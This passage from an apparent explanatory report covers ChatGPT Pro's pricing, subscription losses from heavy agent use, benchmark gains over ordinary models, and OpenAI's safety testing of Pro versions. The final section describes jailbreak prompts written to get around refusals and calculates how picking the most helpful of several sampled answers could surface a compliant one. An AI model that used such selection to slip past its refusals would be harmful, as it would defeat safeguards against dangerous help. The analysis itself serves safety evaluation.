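| o3 | $2 / $8 | $20 / $80 | 10 times |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 / $14 | $21 / $168 | 12 times |
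| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $10 / $50 | Same |

Longer reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the higher rates for o3-pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI already charges for reasoning as output tokens, so a model that reasons ten times as long costs about ten times as much at the ordinary rate. A rate ten or twelve times higher suggests that OpenAI was also paying for work not included in the token count, such as attempts it ran and threw away. It could equally have been charging a premium to customers with hard problems and large budgets.

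With pro mode, OpenAI no longer charges a higher rate per token, but bills for all the tokens used to produce an answer at the model's standard price. OpenRouter warns buyers in *GPT-6 Astra Pro* that pro mode usually makes a request several times as expensive and much slower, because it uses far more reasoning tokens.

A request with 1,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs 28 cents on GPT-5.2, $3.38 on GPT-5.2 Pro and $1.01 on GPT-6 Astra in standard mode. If pro mode uses four times as many output tokens, an invented but reasonable figure, the request costs about $4 on GPT-6 Astra. That is close to the GPT-5.2 Pro price, even though GPT-5.2 Pro's listed rate is twelve times GPT-5.2's and GPT-6 Astra's listed rate is the same in both modes.

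This also explains why GPT-6 Pro costs five times as much per token as GPT-6 on OpenAI's Enterprise rate card. GPT-6 Pro's rates match the ordinary API prices of GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6's rates match those of GPT-6 Sol. The whole gap therefore comes from the choice of model, not the extra work in pro mode.

Even for the older Pro models, the price ratio is only a rough guide to computing. The tenfold figure for o3-pro is based on o3's price after OpenAI cut it; against the earlier price, the ratio was lower. Several attempts at one question can also share some of the work of reading it, so ten attempts needn't cost OpenAI ten times as much as one. OpenAI also varies its prices by speed, charging half the standard rate for GPT-6 Astra requests that can wait and double for faster service.

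A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, either. In Willison's pelican test, GPT-6.2 Astra cost less than GPT-6 Astra at the "high" and "xhigh" settings but more at "max", 88.71 cents against 63.21 cents. Its tokens were a fifth cheaper, but at "max" it wrote about 22,000 of them, compared with about 12,600 for the older model. The test used one drawing per model and setting, and another prompt might reverse the order. For customers who pay by the token, the useful figure is the cost of a finished task on their own kind of work, including failed attempts.

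## 2025: a flat monthly price for heavy use

To make money on a flat $200 a month, OpenAI had to guess how much Pro subscribers would use the plan, and it guessed too low. On January 5, 2025, a month after the launch, Sam Altman posted that "we are currently losing money on openai pro subscriptions" and that people were using the plan "much more than we expected". *Sam Altman says he's losing money on OpenAI's $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) also reported a reply in which Altman said he had chosen the price himself and expected it to make money.

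OpenAI had set the price of Plus just as casually. Altman told Bloomberg Businessweek that the company tested $20 and $42 around the end of 2022, found that people thought $42 was a little too much, and picked $20. A test like that doesn't show how much subscribers will use the service.

Altman gave no figures for the loss on Pro. He blamed heavy use, so by "losing money" he most likely meant that computing cost more than $200 a month per subscriber on average. If he was also counting a share of training and salaries, his remark is weak evidence about Pro in particular, because OpenAI as a whole expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion. The post was also good advertising, since hesitant customers could infer from it that subscribers were getting more than they paid for.

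### How a few heavy users can wipe out the profit

An invented example shows how a $200 plan can lose money even if most subscribers are profitable. Suppose 100 people subscribe. Ninety of them use $50 worth of computing a month, and the other ten use $2,000 worth each. OpenAI takes in $20,000 and spends:

90 × $50 + 10 × $2,000 = $24,500

The plan loses $4,500 a month, although it makes $150 on each of the ninety lighter users. The ten heavy users account for 82% of the cost. With seven heavy users instead of ten, the plan would make a small profit, but with eight it would still lose money. A company setting a price before launch would need to predict the number of heavy users quite precisely.

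Light users are the most likely to leave if the price rises, a problem economists call adverse selection. The table compares a higher price with a limit on heavy use, for the same invented subscribers.

| Monthly price and terms | Revenue | Computing cost | Profit or loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $200, no limit | $20,000 | $24,500 | −$4,500 |
| $250, everyone stays | $25,000 | $24,500 | +$500 |
| $250, 20 light users cancel | $20,000 | $23,500 | −$3,500 |
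| $200, nobody can use more than $1,000 of computing | $20,000 | $14,500 | +$5,500 |

At $250, the plan loses money again if only three light users cancel. The limit works much better and affects ten people, but they chose the plan because it had no limit.

A flat price also encourages people to use ChatGPT more. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another question, so they have no financial reason to save pro mode for hard ones.

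Charging by use would solve both problems, and Altman was already considering it in January 2025. According to heise online's *Usage-based payment*, he thought some people might want to pay $1,000 for computing in one month and much less in others. Later that year, he suggested replacing the flat price with credits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman floats credit-based pricing model for ChatGPT* (2025). As with the API, users would risk a huge bill. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* mentions a company that spent $500 million on Anthropic's Claude in one month, largely because it hadn't limited its employees' access.

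### Agents that run for hours

At launch, Pro subscribers' use was limited by how many requests they could make themselves, but an agent can keep working on one instruction while the subscriber is asleep.

On February 2, 2025, OpenAI released its research agent, deep research, first to Pro subscribers. Given a question, the agent searches the web, adjusts its approach based on what it reads, and writes a report with citations. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) said this would take 5 to 30 minutes. In OpenAI's tests, the agent completed more expert-level tasks when it could make more tool calls, such as searches, so reducing its computing would have made the reports worse.

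OpenAI therefore limited deep research queries even on Pro, which it had sold as unlimited. In the launch post quoted in *We're in Deep Research*, Altman called the agent "very compute-intensive and slow" and gave Pro subscribers 100 queries a month, enough for roughly 8 to 50 hours of the agent's work. OpenAI's explanation, quoted in BGR's *Here's How Often You Can Use Deep Research With ChatGPT Plus*, was that longer research takes more inference compute.

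Later that month, OpenAI raised the Pro quota to 120 queries and gave Plus subscribers 10, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users*. Pro subscribers thus got twelve times as many queries for ten times the price, so for this feature Pro had become close to a bulk purchase, at $1.67 a query instead of $2.

Programming agents can use far more computing power. OpenAI released Codex in May 2025, and Pro was one of the first plans to include it. Programmers could give it several tasks at once, each running separately on OpenAI's computers. By September, OpenAI had seen its GPT-5-Codex model work on a large task for more than seven hours without help. In October, it said that daily use of Codex had grown more than tenfold since early August.

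According to TechSpot, agents can use up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. At that extreme, a single instruction uses as many tokens as someone asking fifty ordinary questions a day would use in almost three weeks. OpenAI's fair-use rules banned scripts and shared accounts, but they did little to limit this kind of use, because the agents were OpenAI's own and a subscriber who ran them all day was using the product as intended.

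### Rival plans and Anthropic's weekly limits

Three of OpenAI's competitors launched expensive personal plans of their own within eight months of ChatGPT Pro.

| Plan | Company | Launch | US price per month at launch | What it offered |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Claude Max | Anthropic | April 2025 | $100 or $200 | 5 or 20 times the usage of the $20 Claude Pro plan |
| Google AI Ultra | Google | May 2025 | $249.99 | Google's highest limits, its best video model, and extras such as online storage |
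| SuperGrok Heavy | xAI | July 2025 | $300 | Grok 4 Heavy, which puts several agents to work on the same question |

Claude Max is the closest parallel to ChatGPT Pro, because many people bought it to run a programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic sold Max as a multiple of its cheaper plan and never called it unlimited. The $200 version gave twenty times the cheaper plan's usage for ten times the price, and it still cost $200 in June 2026.

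Even with those limits, some customers used far more than Anthropic had planned for. The allowance at first reset every five hours, so an agent running day and night could use up more than thirty allowances a week, while someone working normal office hours might start about ten. In July 2025, Anthropic said that some subscribers were running Claude Code continuously, others were sharing or reselling accounts, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan. At the end of August it added weekly limits, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

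Anthropic's experience makes Altman's complaint more believable. Anthropic had a metered plan at the same price and also found that a small group of customers was using far more than they paid for. It limited those customers instead of raising the price for everyone.

### How many people subscribe to Pro

OpenAI has not published how many Pro subscribers it has, how much revenue they bring in or how much they cost to serve. Most of the available figures come from The Information, a technology news site that has obtained some of the company's internal numbers.

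In early 2025, Pro brought in at least $25 million a month, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Pro generates at least $25 million per month for OpenAI*, which cited The Information. At $200 each, that is at least 125,000 subscribers. The Information called its estimate conservative and said Pro was growing faster than OpenAI's enterprise business.

About 35 million people, or 5% of weekly users, paid for Plus or Pro in July 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* (2025), which cites another article in The Information. Almost all of them must have been on Plus.

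A forecast OpenAI made at the start of 2026 narrows the range. The Information reported that the company expected 122 million consumer subscribers that year, mostly on the $8 Go plan, and expected Plus to shrink by 80% to about 9 million. Zitron, in *OpenAI Projects ChatGPT Plus subscriptions to drop by 80%*, dates the report to April 28 and gives the 2025 totals as 44 million for Plus and 3 million for Go. OpenAI expected the number of Pro users to double but remain below 1% of the total.

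One per cent of 122 million is 1.22 million, so Pro had at most about 610,000 subscribers before that number doubled. At $200 each, they would have paid at most $122 million a month, or just under $1.5 billion a year. OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Pro brought in at most about a ninth of that, and probably less, because the plan was growing during the year.

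If Pro came close to 1.2 million subscribers at $200 each, it would bring in about $240 million a month, more than the $180 million from 9 million Plus subscribers. But OpenAI made the forecast before it introduced the $100 plan, and anyone who chose that plan would pay half as much.

OpenAI seems to have missed its overall target. In December 2026, it announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, but that figure includes an undisclosed number of business subscriptions, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

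### Whether Pro still loses money

OpenAI's paid products as a group became much more profitable to run during 2025. Muppidi, in *OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show*, reported that the company's "compute margin" rose from about 52% at the end of 2024 to about 70% in October 2025. This margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of computing for paying users, so at 70%, OpenAI spends $30 of every $100 in revenue on running its models for those users. It excludes the cost of free users and of training. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bergen (2025, *OpenAI sees better margins on business sales, report says*) that the company had not released the figures.

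The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly dramatically improved its compute profit margins* attributes the improvement to cheaper rented computing, more efficient models and "a pricier subscription tier", presumably Pro. If so, Pro had gone from losing money to helping the margin in less than a year. But Pro is too small a part of the overall margin for that figure to show whether this happened. If Pro made up 5% of revenue and cost OpenAI twice what it brought in, the company could still reach a 70% overall margin with a 79% margin on everything else.

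The most direct evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. In June 2026, it bought one of each OpenAI and Anthropic subscription and ran long programming tasks until it had used up the weekly limits. At API prices, it got up to $14,000 worth of tokens a month from OpenAI's $200 plan and about $8,000 worth from Anthropic's. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, the common belief had been that a $200 plan provided at most about $2,000 worth.

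The $14,000 is what an API customer would have paid, not OpenAI's cost, as TechSpot's headline has it. SemiAnalysis's break-even figures imply a much lower cost. It calculated that OpenAI starts to lose money on the $200 plan when a subscriber uses more than 5.7% of the maximum, or about $800 worth of tokens at API prices. If those tokens cost OpenAI $200, its computing costs are about a quarter of the API price. Anthropic's break-even point of 10% of $8,000 gives the same ratio, so SemiAnalysis apparently assumed it for both companies. On that assumption, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance costs OpenAI about $3,500 a month.

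That is still more than seventeen times the subscription price. If all other subscribers cost OpenAI $50 each, as in the invented example, about one in 23 using the full allowance would eliminate the profit. The number who do so is unknown. Someone who mostly chats probably uses well below 5.7% of the allowance, while a programmer who runs Codex all day could easily use more.

The 2026 evidence shows that OpenAI can lose a lot of money on individual Pro subscribers, but it doesn't show that the plan as a whole loses money. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable*, which estimates revenue and costs across all of OpenAI's products, argues that an unprofitable model can still attract customers and help a company raise money for the next one. An unprofitable subscription could do the same, so even a loss on Pro might be worth accepting.

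OpenAI's later changes suggest that it did consider the heaviest users a problem. The $200 plan offered twenty times the Plus allowance for ten times the price. SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for Plus and the $100 Pro plan at 11.4%, twice that of the $200 plan. Constantin reported that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would halve the $200 plan's allowance from October 30. If nothing else had changed since June, that would have removed the bulk discount and raised the plan's break-even point to 11.4%. The cut also gave the heaviest users a reason to buy the new $500 plan.

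## What the Pro models achieved in tests and in mathematics

Pro subscribers can also use OpenAI's ordinary models, so the useful measure of a Pro model is how much better it does than the ordinary model of the same generation. The gains have been clearest in research-level mathematics, genetics data analysis and finding obscure facts on the web. On tests of office work, the Pro models mostly did no better than the ordinary ones and sometimes did worse.

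### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

The exams OpenAI used to test o1 pro mode soon became too easy to tell its best models apart. Two harder tests from outside groups are more informative.

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original problems written by mathematicians, each with an answer that a computer can check. The hardest set, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems, which can take experts weeks to solve, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Two are public samples, and Epoch AI tested models on the other 48, so each problem was worth about two percentage points.

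ARC-AGI, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 uses small games without instructions.

The table compares each Pro model with its ordinary counterpart. The dates are release dates, and a dash marks a missing score.

| Model | Date | Test | Ordinary | Pro |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | – | 13% |
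| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 27% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 48% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 74% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 35% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 83% | – |
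| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, revised | 98% | – |

Epoch AI ran the tests of GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. The score for the ordinary GPT-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The ARC-AGI-2 scores are ARC Prize's, as reported in AIGazine's *GPT-5.4 Models Lead ARC-AGI-2 Performance Rankings*. The remaining figures are from OpenAI's launch announcements, mainly *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

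On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems and the ordinary GPT-5.2 solved eight. The Pro model's lead fell to five problems with GPT-5.4 and two with GPT-5.5, and a lead of two is too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs by Epoch AI, one in ChatGPT and one through the API, but not the same six.

The seven-problem lead may also be partly due to how Epoch AI ran the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes its usual setup, in which a model works through the API, can run Python code and has up to a million tokens for each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro kept timing out in that setup, so the testers entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. That makes the comparison with the ordinary model less exact, but they tested the product that subscribers were paying for.

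OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, so it could in principle have trained its models on them. There is no sign of this in the scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 50% of the 20 problems that Epoch AI withheld from OpenAI and 18% of the 28 that OpenAI has. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% and 25%, respectively.

### How the models got their answers

FrontierMath scores only the final answer, so a model can get full marks without a proof. Several of the mathematicians who wrote the problems looked at GPT-5.2 Pro's work. Ken Ono, a number theorist, liked its solution overall but thought the written explanation lacked rigour. Jay Pantone said its solutions to two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts that Pantone hadn't intended. Joel Hass, who works on geometry and topology, suggested a harder version of a problem it had answered correctly, and GPT-5.2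 Pro solved that too.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved one problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 paper that let it skip much of the work. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the problem's author hadn't known about the paper. Finding such a paper is useful to a researcher, but a solution that relies on it is weaker evidence of mathematical ability than the score suggests.

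Epoch AI also gave the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten more attempts at every Tier 4 problem. The model solved 38% of them at least once, the same share that GPT-5.4 Pro solved in a single run. Epoch AI could pick out the right answers because it had the solutions. A subscriber with an unsolved problem would have no solution to check ten answers against, and so would get more from the Pro model's single run.

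### Research, web searches and office work

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and their Pro versions on other kinds of work:

| Test | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GeneBench (genetics data analysis) | 19.0% | 25.6% | 25.0% | 33.2% |
| BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts on the web) | 82.7% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 90.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert academic questions) | 52.1% | 58.7% | 52.2% | 57.2% |
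| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 39.8% | 42.7% | 41.4% | 43.1% |
| Investment-banking models | 87.3% | 83.6% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| GDPval (tasks from 44 occupations) | 83.0% | 82.0% | 84.9% | 82.3% |

GPT-5.5 Pro's largest proportional gain over GPT-5.5 was on GeneBench, where it solved about a third more tasks. These tasks involve messy data, hidden sources of error and a choice of statistical methods, and many would take an expert several days. On BrowseComp, GPT-5.5 Pro answered about 10% of questions incorrectly, compared with about 16% for GPT-5.5.

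On GDPval, both Pro models scored slightly below their ordinary versions. GPT-5.4 Pro also scored almost four points lower than GPT-5.4 at building investment-banking models. These tasks come with clear instructions, and perhaps the ordinary models already reasoned for long enough. GPT-5.5 Pro's API tokens cost six times as much as GPT-5.5's, which was hard to justify for this kind of work.

OpenAI said that early testers saw big improvements in GPT-5.5 Pro's answers for business, law, education and data science. But the testers were comparing it with GPT-5.4 Pro, so their opinion is little help to a Plus subscriber deciding whether to move to Pro.

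Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to add interactive charts and calculators to its answers at every level from Instant to Extra High, but not with the Pro option.

### Where the tests stand now

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. On Tier 4, it corrected twelve problems and removed seven, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable, because a model could have lost points for correct work on some of the old problems. Comparisons between Pro and ordinary models on the old version are still useful, since both were tested on the same problems.

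GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 in September 2026, solving 40 of the 41 private problems. This was apparently not a Pro result. OpenAI lists it under GPT-6 Astra, and the launch tables have no column for GPT-6 Pro. OpenAI also says that its scores are the highest at any level of reasoning effort, which is set separately from pro mode in the API. A Pro model could have solved only one more problem.

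ARC-AGI has also become too easy to show much difference between models. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. None of the OpenAI entries since July is for a Pro model.

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI had tried these changes on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that model then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

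The 37-point difference between the setups is more than twice the largest gap between a Pro model and an ordinary one in the tables above. Changing the reasoning effort made much less difference in the adapted setup:

| Reasoning effort | Score, adapted setup | Cost of the run |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 99.9% | $18,817 |
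| Extra high | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The run cost less at each higher level of effort. Presumably the model wasted fewer moves when it reasoned more before each one, so it made fewer requests. A setting that uses more computing per step can therefore cost less on tasks with many steps.

### Research with models that subscribers could use

Epoch AI also keeps a list of unsolved mathematical problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of them when Epoch AI first tested it. It made some new observations on one problem, but the problem's author had expected observations of that kind and thought them fairly uninteresting.

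GPT-5.4 Pro later became the first model to solve a problem on the list, according to *Epoch confirms GPT5.4 Pro solved a frontier math open problem*. It was a Ramsey theory problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Ramsey theory studies how large a structure can grow before some pattern becomes unavoidable. Will Brian, the UNC Charlotte mathematician who had contributed the problem, confirmed the solution, and there were plans to publish it.

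This is the best evidence that a Pro model in the subscription could produce new mathematics. It doesn't show that the Pro setting was necessary. Once testers had a general scaffold, meaning software that guides a model through a long task, the ordinary GPT-5.4 and models from Anthropic and Google also solved the problem.

Outside mathematics, OpenAI's best example comes from Derya Unutmaz, the immunologist who had used o1 pro mode on a free research subscription. Given a dataset with 62 samples and nearly 28,000 genes, GPT-5.5 Pro wrote a detailed report with findings and questions for further study. Unutmaz, who supplied the data, said the report would have taken the lab's team months. OpenAI mentions no independent check of the report, so the example is better evidence of time saved than of a discovery.

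GPT-6 Astra has solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but these aren't known to be Pro results. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues the problems, chose 68 that were important and unsolved. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300, and had to submit a proof that Lean could check.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions took about 15 and 16 hours and cost $218 and $247, each more than a month of Pro 200. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra solved three more, but Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 in total.

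One of those three was Problem 1 in Bloom's catalogue. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384. The model later became available to Plus as well as Pro subscribers.

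### Results from inside OpenAI

Some of the mathematics OpenAI has publicised came from models or tools that no subscriber had at the time. An internal version of GPT-5.5, working in custom software, helped find a new proof about Ramsey numbers, which OpenAI says was later verified in Lean. OpenAI announced the proof on the same page as GPT-5.5 Pro, so it could easily be credited to that model by mistake.

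On the day it introduced GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published two results about prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced that number to 240, and GPT-6 Astra helped reduce it to 186. The other result concerned unusually large gaps between primes and improved part of a formula that had stood for more than 80 years. OpenAI released the proofs and a shortened version of the model's reasoning.

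An OpenAI model also settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a flat surface. The written proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to build up an advanced result that the written proof could cite. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have said little about how they obtained their most impressive results, including how many attempts they made or how much computing they used. Subscribers therefore can't tell whether the same model would have found these results at a setting available in ChatGPT.

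### How quickly ordinary models caught up

One objection to paying for a Pro model is that the next ordinary model will soon be as good. The table shows how long ordinary models took to catch up, counted in months from the Pro model's release to the ordinary model's.

| Pro model | Test | Pro score | Ordinary model that passed it | Months |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| GPT-5 Pro, August 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 13% | GPT-5.2, December 2025 (17%) | 4 |
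| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 31% | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (35%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 83.3% | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (85.0%) | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | BrowseComp | 89.3% | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (90.4%) | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | BrowseComp | 90.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (90.4%) | 3 |

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released between GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.2, may have already matched GPT-5 Pro's score. Epoch AI later found a grading error and credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem, which would raise its score to about 15%, still below GPT-5.2's.

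So the objection is largely right. On these tests, a Pro model's lead lasted between one and four months. Pro cost $180 a month more than Plus during this period, so someone who subscribed only for the better model paid at most about $720 extra to get a given score early. The later model was also usually much cheaper to run. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4, and its output tokens cost less than a fifth as much.

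Newer models have also brought larger gains than the Pro setting. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.73 per task, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Eight months later, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task. By comparison, the Pro version of GPT-5.4 scored only about nine points higher than the standard version.

Humanity's Last Exam is an exception, because the ordinary models showed no sign of pulling ahead on it. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 58.7% with tools in March 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% about six months later, even though it was far ahead in mathematics. The small difference doesn't prove that the older model was better, since OpenAI may have changed the tools or other test conditions in that time.

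OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on the same day as GPT-5.5, so subscribers who kept Pro still had a model that scored higher than the standard one. GPT-5.5 Pro led GPT-5.5 by about eight points on GeneBench and by two problems on FrontierMath Tier 4.

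## How the Pro models and features were tested for safety

Before OpenAI releases a new model, it tests whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. It reports the results in a system card, which also describes the model's safeguards. Most of these results are for ordinary models, and OpenAI has usually relied on them for the Pro versions too. They may understate what a Pro version can do, because extra inference compute has made Pro models better at genetics and research mathematics and could also make them better at dangerous work.

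### The Preparedness Framework

The rules for these tests come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its second version, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be the current one. It covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and sets two thresholds in each of three areas:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process of making one without human help |
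| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

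A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical needs them during development as well.

The tests are meant to show roughly the most that a malicious user could get out of a model. The framework therefore calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available scaffolds and "the highest-capability tier of system settings". OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

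Pro mode looks like such a setting, so on a plain reading OpenAI should test it. But the framework applies to a new release only if the release could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides doubtful cases.

### From o1 pro mode to GPT-5.5 Pro

OpenAI's December 2024 announcement gave scores for o1 pro mode in mathematics, programming and science, but no separate safety results. The lack of safety results probably mattered little at the time. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

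When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the o3 system card because both used the same underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, replied that the whole point of a *system* card is that "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He added that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment, it should say so. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro on the charts, since its results were presumably different. These exchanges appear in the comments on *The current SOTA [state-of-the-art] model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026), a post about later Pro models.

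OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5 Pro. In a passage from the *GPT-5 System Card* quoted in the same comments, the company called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro model's and said it hadn't rerun the tests, except in biology. The ordinary model was close to the High threshold in biology, and OpenAI acknowledged that parallel computing could raise some scores.

By the end of the year, OpenAI's models were also getting close to the High risk level in cybersecurity. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that their scores had risen from 27% to 76% in three months on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a test system. OpenAI said on December 10 that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It released GPT-5.2 Pro the next day, and Mahajan and the co-author could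 not find a system card for it.

The researchers had noticed this by accident while preparing a safety evaluation of another model. They spent $6,000 running GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the ordinary GPT-5.2 on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, and it did much better than they expected. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro without tools scored about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, did with tools. Their best guess was that GPT-5.2 Pro had led on some biology tasks with both beneficial and harmful uses for at least two months without any published safety results.

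In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only the ordinary GPT-5.4. In a post about the release, Mahajan and a co-author wrote that the Pro model was highly unlikely to pose catastrophic risks, mostly because OpenAI's filters applied to it as well. They objected to the precedent and to leaving researchers with a poor picture of what the best systems could do. They later corrected the post to say that they had missed OpenAI's earlier explanations and that the Pro models were probably the ordinary models with extra software. They still recommended that a small outside team test new models soon after release, and named cost as the main obstacle.

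OpenAI was more explicit about GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the ordinary model's results are again generally strong proxies for the Pro version's, but OpenAI tested Pro separately where that setting could "materially impact" the risks or the safeguards needed. The policy is sensible, though OpenAI alone decides which cases qualify.

### How well the ordinary model stands in for Pro

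OpenAI's argument is strongest in cybersecurity. An exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, either works or doesn't, so someone with the ordinary model can make many attempts and keep the one that works. A Pro model's ability to choose among attempts therefore adds less. OpenAI's tests can also account for repeated attempts. For example, ExploitBench, which OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, combines the results of five attempts at each flaw.

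In biology, a user may need weeks in a laboratory to check an answer, and a novice may not be able to tell whether it was right even then. A model that picks the best of its own answers is therefore more useful. OpenAI also thinks that an attacker would need repeated help with troubleshooting over many steps. Even a modest gain in reliability matters a lot over that many steps, and OpenAI advertised o1 pro mode for its reliability.

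OpenAI's filters check prompts and answers, so they should work on a Pro answer much as they do on an ordinary one, but it is less certain that refusals carry over. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the prompts in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Suppose a Pro model makes five independent attempts at each prompt, with the same chance of refusing each time. A majority vote would refuse 99.5% of the time. But at least one attempt would comply 36% of the time, so a checker that picked the most helpful-looking answer could often choose one that complied. OpenAI hasn't said how its Pro models choose an answer, so outsiders can't tell whether the Pro setting makes refusals stronger or weaker.

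### What the GPT-6 tests covered

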